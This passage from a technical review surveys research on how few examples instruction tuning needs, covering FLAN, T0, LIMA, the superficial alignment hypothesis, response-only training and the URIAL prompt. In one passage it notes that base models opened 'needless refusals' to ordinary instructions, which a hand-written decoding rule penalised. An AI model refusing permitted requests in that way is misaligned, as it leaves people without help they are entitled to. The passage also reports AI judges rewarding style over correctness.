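|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 41.9 |
| Best single copy | 1 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 1 | 48.8 |
| Combined model | 1 | 50.0 |
| RandOpt | 50 | 56.3 |

The combined model gives only one answer, so voting can't explain its 8.1-point gain. The noise must therefore have contained useful changes to the weights. But combining many scored copies and repeating the process is a directed search, much like evolution strategies. A typical random copy is far less useful, and even the best single copy gained only 1.6 points.

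Strong single copies seem to exist, but they can be hard to find. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) used the scores of earlier copies to choose which change to try next. In ten runs on Countdown with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 15.5% to an average of 19.7%. One run produced a model that scored 34.5%, but later runs produced nothing close to it, even with the same set of search directions.

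Gröger and colleagues ran the broadest test, repeating the random search on GSM8K with 18 models. For each model, they made 300 noisy copies at each of several noise levels, kept the 20 that scored highest on 32 problems, and tested those on 64 new ones. They counted a copy as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original model by at least 10 points on the new problems.

The search found experts for 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20% of the selected copies were experts. The share was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B and 68% for the Qwen2.5-7B base model, but at most 3% for ten models. With only 64 problems, a copy no better than the original could gain 10 points by luck up to 5% of the time, so a share of 3% is hardly evidence of experts. The other eight models had convincing results, and six of them are from the Qwen family.

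A share of 87% is too high to be luck, and these copies answered without a vote. So the claim that good solutions lie close to the starting weights still holds for some models and tasks, though a good solution may be a fairly superficial improvement. In this same model, Qwen2.5-3B, Gan and Isola traced 19.0 points of the gain on GSM8K to answer format.

Random noise rarely produces the changes involved in instruction following. Gröger and colleagues ran the same search on the nine behaviours for which they had trained shift adapters, such as answering in French or repeating the input, and found an expert in only 12 of 162 combinations of model and behaviour. Experts were more common when the trained vector still worked after large changes to its strength or direction. The search found experts in 17% of the quarter of combinations where the vector was most robust to these changes, and in none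 of the quarter where it was least robust. No noisy copy of any model qualified as an expert at answering in French, although a trained constant vector could produce that behaviour. A good solution can therefore be close to the starting weights and still be too rare to find without training.

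## Instruction tuning on a few examples

Unlike random noise, training examples move the parameters toward following instructions. If the standard argument is right, a good base model should need few examples, and what it learns from them should carry over to instructions they don't cover. A fair test must use kinds of instructions that aren't in the training data, because a model can do well on new examples of a familiar task just by learning that task.

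### Unseen kinds of task

Two groups ran this test on a large scale in 2021. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) collected 62 existing datasets and sorted them by task into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset they wrote ten templates that phrase the task as an instruction. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on most of the clusters, tested it on one they had left out, and repeated this with other clusters left out. They called the fine-tuned model FLAN.

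FLAN beat GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning used about 246 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens), one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion tokens in the pre-training data. Fine-tuning helped much less with tasks phrased as finishing a sentence or paragraph. FLAN outperformed its own base model on only three of seven such tasks, presumably because a base model already continues text.

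When Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from the training data and kept only the inputs and outputs, the model did much worse on unseen tasks, which suggests that practice at many tasks was not enough on its own. As they raised the number of training clusters from one to seven, average performance on three unseen clusters kept improving, with no sign of levelling off.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, left four types of task out of training: inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and choosing between the meanings of an ambiguous word. Their model, T0, has 11 billion parameters, about one-sixteenth as many as GPT-3, but it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 unseen datasets and beat its own base model on all 11. Raising the average number of prompt wordings per training dataset from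 one to 5.7 improved the median score on 8 of the 11.

The two groups got different results with small models. Wei and colleagues found large gains on unseen tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but their models with 8 billion or fewer got worse. They suggest that learning the training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity. Sanh and colleagues saw improvement even in a version of T0 with 3 billion parameters. They point out that their base model had first learned to fill in missing text and then to continue it, and that their prompts were more varied. Neither group tested these explanations, but the number of parameters alone clearly does not determine whether a base model is good enough.

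In both studies, "unseen" means absent from fine-tuning. Sanh and colleagues checked that the test data had not leaked into the pre-training corpus, but they note that many websites consist of trivia questions followed by answers. Pre-training on such pages already trains a base model to answer questions, and they suspect that this implicit training explains much of what base models can do without fine-tuning.

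### LIMA's 1,000 examples

FLAN's training data included up to 30,000 examples from each dataset. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 examples in total, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, filtering for quality. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted the last 50 from an existing instruction dataset. They deliberately varied the prompts but kept all the responses in the style of a helpful assistant. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on these examples without reinforcement learning.

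Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57%. The most informative comparison is with a model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned from the same base model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The workers tended to prefer LIMA, although it was fine-tuned on about one-fiftieth as many examples.

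Zhou and colleagues also graded responses themselves. They rated 25 of 50 responses excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts with no similar format in the training data, nine responses were excellent and four failed. These samples are too small to tell whether LIMA did worse on unfamiliar formats, but it could handle many of them. The test is not fully independent of the training data. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of the training prompts and 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. Different groups of them wrote the two sets, but the groups had been in contact, so their prompts may share ideas.

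LIMA's training was very short. With 32 examples per step, one pass through the data takes about 31 steps, and Zhou and colleagues chose a version of the model from between the fifth and tenth passes. The learning rate started at 1 × 10⁻⁵ and fell steadily. With an Adam-type optimiser, even a weight that moved in the same direction at every step would have changed by only about 0.002. This fits the argument's assumption that training is short and takes small steps. But Zhou and colleagues did not measure how far the weights moved or try moving them further, so LIMA's success does not show that it generalised because its weights stayed close to their pre-trained values.

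They found that as training went on, the model became worse at predicting held-out responses from Stack Exchange, which normally means that a model is overfitting, yet its own responses got better. This is hard to reconcile with any account based on fitting the training data. Because of this mismatch, they ignored the held-out loss and chose the final version by looking at its answers to 50 other prompts.

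### Quality, variety and quantity

To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its responses from 1 to 6. They used 2,000 examples for most of these tests because training the smaller model on 1,000 was less stable.

Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by 0.5. Filtered Stack Exchange data also did better than the same amount of wikiHow data, which has good responses but only "how to" prompts. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of Stack Exchange prompts, but acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways. Using sixteen times as much filtered Stack Exchange data left the grades about the same.

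The kernel from the theory section offers one explanation. Training on an example changes the response to another instruction only if their gradients overlap. A new kind of question can add a gradient direction that the data don't yet cover, while more questions of a familiar kind mostly repeat existing ones. This would also explain why FLAN kept improving as its training data covered more types of task.

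A few examples of the right kind could make a large difference. LIMA's original 1,000 training examples contained only single exchanges, and in six of ten test conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the data, trained a new model from the base model, and tested it on the same ten opening prompts.

| | 1,000 examples | With 30 conversations added |
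|---|---|---|
| Failed responses | 15 of 42 | 1 of 46 |
| Excellent responses | 45.2% | 76.1% |

In another trial, they added six examples that specified the answer's structure, such as a product page with three named parts. The new model could then write a marketing plan with the sections a user listed, although the data contained no marketing plans. They tested only a few such prompts and give no scores. Still, it is hard to see how 30 conversations or six examples could teach these skills to a model that had none of the underlying ability.

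### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis as a general explanation. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" in conversations with people. They reason that if alignment mostly teaches style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

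The hypothesis overlaps with the standard argument but makes a different claim, about where a model's abilities come from. It could still be true if fine-tuning moved the weights a long way, as long as the model learned little except format.

Human preferences are weak evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because people may prefer a well-presented answer that is wrong. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used an AI judge to demonstrate this problem. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and, for each test task, another copy on 1,000 examples of that task. The tasks were GSM8K, which consists of math word problems, and SubQA, whose questions require linking two facts. GPT-4o then compared the models' responses, using the instructions from the LIMA study.

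| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA data | Judge preferred task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong, but on SubQA it preferred the more accurate model. A win in such a comparison may therefore reflect better style, better answers or both.

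Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, also found that training on the LIMA data did little to improve performance in mathematics. They compared Llama 2 base models trained on these data with Meta's own chat models. They also trained only the output layer of each base model to imitate the chat model's next-token probabilities. An output layer can change which words the model chooses but not how it processes the text, so they count whatever this layer can learn as superficial.

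| Model | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base trained on LIMA data | 5.8% | 11.4% | 42% | 51% |
| Base with new output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Meta's chat model | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

On GSM8K, the new output layer recovered a little over half of the chat models' advantage. In one problem about the total cost of several boxes of pastries, the base model simply added up the prices per dozen. With the new output layer, the model worked step by step and correctly calculated the three costs as $204, $160 and $330, but gave their total as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. This example suggests that a better layout helped the model use arithmetic it could already do, but did not make that arithmetic reliable.

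The new output layer also reproduced the chat models' behaviour on harmful requests, whereas training on the LIMA data made the base model's responses to them more harmful. The 7-billion-parameter chat model had a harmfulness score of 1.00, while the base model scored 3.84 before training on the LIMA data and 4.63 after. Only 13 of LIMA's examples involved harmful or toxic prompts. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that these were too few to stop Llama 2, once trained to follow instructions, from following harmful ones as well.

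### Small datasets on newer base models

In recent experiments, too, the first examples brought the largest gains. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B to extract overlapping, unique and conflicting information from texts. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data greatly improved the model. A quarter of the data made it competitive with the much larger Qwen-3.6-35B, and the remaining three-quarters added only a little.

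More data can still help. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), increasing the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000 in LoRA runs on Qwen3 models lowered held-out loss by about 20% on a leasing dataset and about 8% on a security dataset. These percentage reductions were nearly the same for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025), Qwen2-1.5B kept improving as its set of selected instructions grew from 10,000 to 20,000 and then 50,000.

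The Qwen3 experiments measured performance on the same kind of data the models were trained on, so they show how quickly a model learns a task, not how well it handles new instructions. The loss figures call for extra caution because LIMA's responses improved while its loss on held-out examples got worse.

Lambert puts the amount needed for a general-purpose assistant much higher. About a million prompts can prepare a model for excellent reinforcement learning, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that, although small, focused datasets work well for chat alone. Lambert thinks LIMA showed that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on tests of chat quality, but those gains do not always extend to harder abilities. Better post-training can also improve a model a lot with little change to the base model. The second version of OLMoE Instruct changed only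 the post-training, and its average score on a set of common tests rose from 35 to 48.

### Gains that continue with more examples

The main objection to the superficial alignment hypothesis is that performance does not level off after a handful of examples. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on datasets of increasing size, starting from 100 examples. They tested the models on mathematics, SubQA, programming and instruction following. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law:

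$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, the fitted constants are *a* = 19.47 and *b* = 7.66. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives 19.47 × 1,000^(1/7.66) ≈ 48%, close to the measured 46.5%. Using ten times as many examples multiplies the predicted accuracy by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. The table shows the fitted curves' predictions for this model on each task.

| Task and training data | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Full dataset | Relative gain per doubling |
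|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 36% | 48% | 62% (7,500) | 9.5% |
| Linked facts (SubQA) | 21% | 28% | 32% (2,700) | 9.3% |
| Programming (StarCoder) | 33% | 36% | 40% (10,000) | 3.0% |
| Instruction following (Conifer) | 46% | 56% | 64% (5,000) | 6.0% |
| Instruction following (Dolly) | 38% | 43% | 49% (15,000) | 3.3% |

The two instruction-following rows use the same test, IFEval, but different training data. Conifer's prompts contain many explicit constraints, as IFEval's do, while Dolly's are mostly plain questions and requests. According to the fitted curves, 1,000 Conifer examples help more than 15,000 Dolly examples. The results agree with LIMA that the choice of examples can matter more than their number.

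The formula is only approximate. It predicts a score of zero with no examples, and a score of 100% for Llama 3 8B on mathematics at about 280,000 examples. Each curve is based on only a few dataset sizes, and on SubQA the formula predicts 28% at 1,000 examples, where the measured score was 36%. But the objection depends only on scores rising with more examples, which they did in every model family and on every task.

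To see what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes of Llama 3 models on GSM8K and SubQA. The training examples broke each problem into smaller questions and answered them in order. The models had largely learned this format after 100 examples. Training on more examples reduced format errors very little, but reasoning errors continued to fall. Someone glancing at the output after 100 examples might therefore think that training had succeeded, because even wrong answers looked right.

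This contradicts the idea that a few examples are enough for full performance. It is less clear that the models learned abilities they lacked after pre-training. Every run made three passes through its data, so larger datasets also meant more training, about 1,400 steps for the full GSM8K dataset compared with 150 for 100 examples. Supervised fine-tuning may also be an inefficient way to bring out an existing ability. Morris and colleagues found that training the same 13 parameters raised a Qwen model's GSM8K score more with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning.

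In the same experiments, a base model that started out better at a task stayed better as the data grew. On the fitted curves for mathematics, Llama 2 7B reaches only 21% with all 7,500 examples, less than Llama 3 8B reaches with 100. Llama 3 70B scores as high with 100 examples as Llama 3 8B does with about 2,500. A better base model evidently needs fewer examples to reach a given score, though further examples still help whichever base model is used.

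### Measuring what fine-tuning has to add

The dispute comes partly from the wording of the hypothesis, which leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" undefined and does not specify how good the fine-tuned model has to be. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replace these terms with a quantity that researchers can at least estimate.

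They define a task *T* by its possible inputs and outputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches that score. If the program may also use the weights θ of a model, without counting them towards its length, the definition becomes

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

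Without a language model, a program that solves 90% of school-level maths problems would presumably have to be very long, because it would need code for understanding English and planning a solution. With a good language model available, the program might need to contain only a short prompt. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without the model but only a short one with it.

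Vergara-Browne and colleagues can then put three ways of adapting a model on the same scale:

- A data program contains training examples. It fine-tunes the model on them and then answers questions with the result.
- An adapter program contains the trained numbers of an adapter such as LoRA and adds them to the model.
- A prompt program contains worked examples or a description of the task, which it places before each question. The weights stay the same.

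The programs are Python scripts, and standard software libraries do not count towards their length. Most of the length comes from the stored data, numbers or prompt.

Data and prompt programs use the model to compress their text. With a method called arithmetic coding, a token to which the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 90% takes about 0.15. The response "The result is 4 ." from the first section, with the probabilities given there, would take about 5.1 bits. Good responses therefore take few bits to store if the base model already gives them high probability. In a data program, the number of bits needed also falls as the program runs, because it trains on each batch of examples before it unpacks the next.

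Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and two Olmo3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. They took each base model from the end of its first stage of pre-training. This makes it less likely that the models had already been trained on large amounts of instruction data, which developers often add in later stages.

Some short programs raised scores substantially. With no adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Another, of 3,992 bits, raised Olmo3-7B's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The shortest successful programs were mostly prompts, so these results probably involved no change to the weights. Data programs scored best at medium lengths, and adapters scored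 best at the longest lengths.

Instruction following took more information. The best IFEval scores required programs of a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, which is still far less than the terabytes of text used in pre-training.

Pre-training was essential. The table shows the best scores found for Olmo3-7B at any program length.

| Starting weights | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% | 26.6% |
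| Pre-trained | 67.6% | 68.5% |

Some IFEval instructions only set a simple rule, such as avoiding commas, and meaningless text can satisfy those by accident. The 26.6% therefore does not mean that a model with random starting weights learned to follow a quarter of its instructions.

### How this answers the objection

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that the hypothesis should specify a target score, because a short program may reach a high score even if the highest possible score takes much more information. Olmo3-32B, for example, scored 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits and 78.4% with one of about 1.2 million bits, which is about 275 times as long. Much longer programs did not improve the score substantially, but the researchers accept that getting the most out of the model might take considerably more information.

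The results for the smaller models support the hypothesis less. With 100,000 bits, SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B were still far below their best scores on both GSM8K and IFEval. SmolLM3 kept improving on GSM8K until about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model, so the best program found for that task was no shorter than a complete new set of weights.

Post-training made short programs much more effective. For SmolLM3, the best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. For both models, lengthening the programs beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as evidence that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. But both models' post-training data included training data for these two tests, so some of the improvement may come from training directly for them.

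They also argue, in reply to Chen and colleagues, that there is no reason to count only what an output layer can learn as superficial. When they trained just the output layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than the best alternatives. By their measure, a change can be superficial even if it affects the middle of the network, as long as it takes few bits to describe.

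### The limits of upper bounds

No algorithm can compute task complexity in general, so researchers can only look for programs that work, each of which gives an upper bound. The bound is good evidence that a short program is enough, since anyone can run the 4,358-bit program and check its score. Finding only a long program doesn't show that the task needs one, because a much shorter program might exist that nobody has found. SmolLM3 may therefore not need 50 billion bits to reach its best GSM8K score.

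For the same reason, the low scores with random weights do not rule out a better program. A program that contained all of Olmo3-7B's pre-trained weights and ignored the random ones would score as well as the pre-trained model. At 16 bits per weight, it would be about 112 billion bits long, and no one knows how far it could be shortened. The hypothesis requires that the tasks be complex without the pre-trained model. This is very plausible for mathematics and instruction following, but upper bounds cannot establish it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot measure how much information about a task a model contains.

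Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. If the best program found for one model is shorter than the best found for another, the difference might come from the search rather than the models. The programming language also matters. In theory, switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for a program of several megabytes but may not be for one of 545 bytes, especially when software libraries don't count toward the length.

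A program's length doesn't measure the work of finding it, so a short program may also be hard to find. LIMA's dataset is small, but Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is the effort of writing and selecting such examples.

Finally, the amount of information that fine-tuning adds doesn't show how far the weights move, because a short program can move them a long way. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, 100 steps of evolution strategies moved a model 87 times as far as reinforcement learning did. To repeat that run, a program would need to store only the seed of the random number generator and the scores of the 30 noisy copies at each step. Those 3,000 scores take up about 48,000 bits at 16 bits each.

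## Instruction following without instruction-response training

Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples paired an instruction with a good response. Other researchers have fine-tuned models without such pairs, and in some experiments have not fine-tuned them at all. If a model still follows instructions under these conditions, it must have learned most of the mapping from instructions to responses in pre-training.

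### Training on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on the responses from the LIMA data, leaving the instruction field empty in every example. The training data therefore showed only what good responses look like.

On AlpacaEval, an AI judge compared each model's answers with those of the same base model fine-tuned on LIMA's full instruction-response pairs. Two equally good models would each win half the time. After correcting for answer length, the response-only models won 43.3% of comparisons for Llama and 43.7% for OLMo, while the untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

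A response can reveal its instruction by restating it, and slightly under 10% of LIMA's responses begin that way. When Hewitt and colleagues removed most of these restatements, the response-only OLMo model still had a win rate of 43.3%. The chat template might also help, because it labels the speakers "user" and "assistant". When they changed the labels to "A" and "B", the Llama model had a win rate of 41.8%.

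An example with invented probabilities shows how this can work. Suppose a base model reads "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and gives 90% probability to continuing with more requests, 8% to a tiramisu recipe and 2% to an answer that fits some other request. Response-only training then makes any answer-like text 50 times as likely, relative to the rest. After rescaling, the tiramisu recipe has a probability of 68%, the wrong answers 17% and more requests 15%. The recipe is now the most likely continuation, even though training added no information about which answer fits, because the base model already preferred it to the wrong answers.

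Hewitt and colleagues tested for that preference on instructions from Alpaca. The base Llama model gave the right response a higher probability than a response to another, randomly chosen instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% for the base model and 74.3% for the tuned one. The test is easy, because the topic alone often separates the two responses, but instruction fine-tuning did not raise either model's score.

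An, Kim and Kim (2024) ran a similar experiment with human judges in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They trained four base models on the responses from Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA, and three students rated the answers to 805 instructions. The table shows the share of answers the students found unacceptable after training on instruction-response pairs and after training on responses alone.

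| Base model | Untuned | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% / 2% | 3% / 13% | 7% / 13% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 1% / 5% | 3% / 16% | 5% / 8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 96% | 1% / 5% | 4% / 11% | 3% / 5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 99% | 8% / 13% | 7% / 18% | 14% / 17% |

Training on instruction-response pairs improved results further in every case, but by much less than training on responses alone had. The pairs mattered somewhat more when an instruction contained several precise requirements. On a test that counts how many such requirements an answer meets, Llama-3.1-8B met 36% untuned, 69% after training on Alpaca's responses and 77% after training on its pairs. Across the four models, training on responses alone produced 80% to 90% of the gain from training on pairs. One prompt was for exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The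 model trained only on responses put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

Refusing harmful requests is a stricter test, because the model has to decide which instructions call for a refusal. An and colleagues mixed 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses, again without instructions. With Alpaca's responses, this training raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 42% to 88%, close to the 92% it reached with pairs. They conclude that response-only models approach the refusal rates of models trained on pairs, but only some of their results support this. In seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the response-only model's refusal rate was more than 25 percentage points lower. Mistral trained on Dolly's responses refused 39%, compared with 87% after training on pairs. A base model can evidently learn to match refusals to harmful requests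 without training on pairs, but much less reliably than it matches ordinary responses to ordinary requests.

The responses do not have to come from an instruction dataset. An and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 news article excerpts. GPT-4 rated its answers 3.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for the base model and 3.70 for the model trained on LIMA's responses. However, GPT-4o had first rewritten the excerpts in the tone of a friendly assistant, so the training data still contained examples of how an assistant writes.

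*Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024) has a similar weakness, because the improvement it reports might come from GPT-4's way of writing. It trained models on GPT-4's continuations of ordinary text. Only 0.7% of a sample contained instructional content, and filtering out instructions and conversations changed the benchmark score from 6.28 to 6.26, so stray instructions do not explain the improvement.

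### Training on one narrow task

Response-only training still shows a model what a good general answer looks like. Hewitt and colleagues removed this information too by fine-tuning each model on input-output pairs from a single task, with outputs that would be bad answers to most requests. They again compared each model with one tuned on LIMA.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
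|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems, from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes, from the name of the dish | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games, from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models answered ordinary questions normally, except after training on chess. When asked how US states got their names, the recipe model began with a hyphen, as its training recipes did, then listed states and the origins of their names. The maths model used the GSM8K style on problems that resembled GSM8K. On most other instructions, the main sign of its training was that it tended to end with four hash signs and a number, which is how GSM8K marks a final answer.

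Training on poems usefully changed how the model answered questions about states, because the general habit of answering carried over but the verse did not. In terms of the kernel, the poem examples apparently shared gradient directions for "respond to this text, then stop" with almost every instruction, but shared the directions for writing verse only with similar requests. Hewitt and colleagues did not measure gradients, so this explanation remains a guess.

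The effect does not always occur. Nearly all of the chess model's outputs were chess games, whatever the instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because games start with one of very few moves, which makes the opening tokens easy to learn. Narrow training can also destroy instruction following in a model that already has it. Fine-tuning on Countdown cut an instruct model's AlpacaEval score to zero.

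A win rate of 20% to 30% is far below the 50% that would indicate equality with the LIMA model, and AI judges can reward style over correctness. These results show that narrow training often makes a base model answer questions, but they provide little evidence about whether the answers are right.

### Three hand-written rules

If so many kinds of training produce instruction following, the necessary change may be simple. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues left the weights of Llama-2-7B alone and adjusted its output probabilities with three rules:

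1. The longer the response gets, the more likely the model becomes to end it.
2. Fifteen tokens have their scores raised or lowered by fixed amounts at every step.
3. Every token already used in the response becomes less likely.

The adjusted probability of a token *w* after the text **x** is

$$p_a(w \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid \mathbf{x})\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid \mathbf{x})}{Z(\mathbf{x})}$$

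where *Z* rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 60% and "The" 40%, and the rules lower the score for "I" by 3. This multiplies its probability by *e*⁻³, or about 0.05, before rescaling. "The" then has a probability of 93%. The real rules do penalise "I", along with "We" and "should", because the base model used these words to begin needless refusals.

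With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned model, about the same as the best result from narrow training. Removing the first rule lowered this to 10.4%, removing the second to 16.3%, and removing the third to 14.3%. None of the rules refers to the content of the instruction, so the connection between instruction and answer has to come from the base model. The second rule resembles the random output biases that Dufour and colleagues tested, except that people chose the tokens and set the amounts by hand, using a separate set of instructions, so the rules contain some knowledge of what good answers look like. The answers were often poor. Hewitt and colleagues print three that they did not select for quality, and they consider only one of them really good.

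### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version token by token. They had the chat model answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same instruction and the answer so far, and looked up where the chat model's next token ranked among the base model's choices.

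The fine-tuned model's token was also the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. Most of the words that conveyed facts were also top-ranked by the base model. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had been through supervised fine-tuning only.

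Chen and colleagues, who retrained only the output layer of Llama 2, also found that the two models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of an answer. The new output layer removed nearly all of the difference there, but less of it later in the answer.

The method makes the models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model always continues text that the chat model has written. For example, the base model answers the question after "Thank you for asking! The", but it probably would not have begun that way on its own. If the models agreed at 77.7% of positions, and agreement at each position were independent, they would agree on ten tokens in a row only 8% of the time.

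Counting tokens also gives each one equal weight. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and it could still be very hard to work out which of the other moves to change. In the pastry problem from the previous section, the chat model wrote a total of $694, but the base model's first choice for the leading digit was 8. That one token determined whether the answer was right, and it had nothing to do with style.

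### Prompting a base model

Lin and colleagues reasoned that if tuning mostly changes style, a prompt might have the same effect. Their prompt, URIAL, leaves the weights unchanged. It contains general instructions for an assistant and three fixed examples, about 1,000 tokens in all. The example answers start by engaging with the question, list their points in order and end with a summary. In one example, the assistant declines a request for ways to torture a friend and offers other advice.

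They tested it on 1,000 instructions, with AI judges scoring the answers from 1 to 5.

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Developer's tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, the prompt did better than the developer's fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues still expect tuning to be necessary for tasks such as programming, mathematics and acting as an agent. Chen and colleagues' results support this for mathematics, where URIAL raised Llama-2-7B's GSM8K score only from 3.7% to 4.9%, while the chat model scored 23.0%. URIAL worked much better on harmful requests, lowering the harmfulness score from 3.84 to 1.29, close to the chat model's 1.00.

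Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, using MT-Bench, where every question has a follow-up. In all nine pairs, the developer's tuned model had a higher average score than the base model with URIAL. Each cell below gives the score for the first answer, then the follow-up.

| Base model | URIAL | Developer's tuned model |
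|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 6.61 | 7.37 / 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 5.86 | 7.31 / 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 5.31 | 8.27 / 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 5.09 | 8.96 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 5.04 | 8.96 / 9.03 |

Prompting did better only on first answers, and only for two older models, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. It did much worse for the newer Llama models and GPT-4, whose developers had post-trained them on far more than three examples.

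Part of URIAL's success came from its decoding method. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples in the prompt and 7.00 with URIAL. The penalty works much like Hewitt and colleagues' third rule. Random sampling and repetition often make base models look worse at following instructions than they are.

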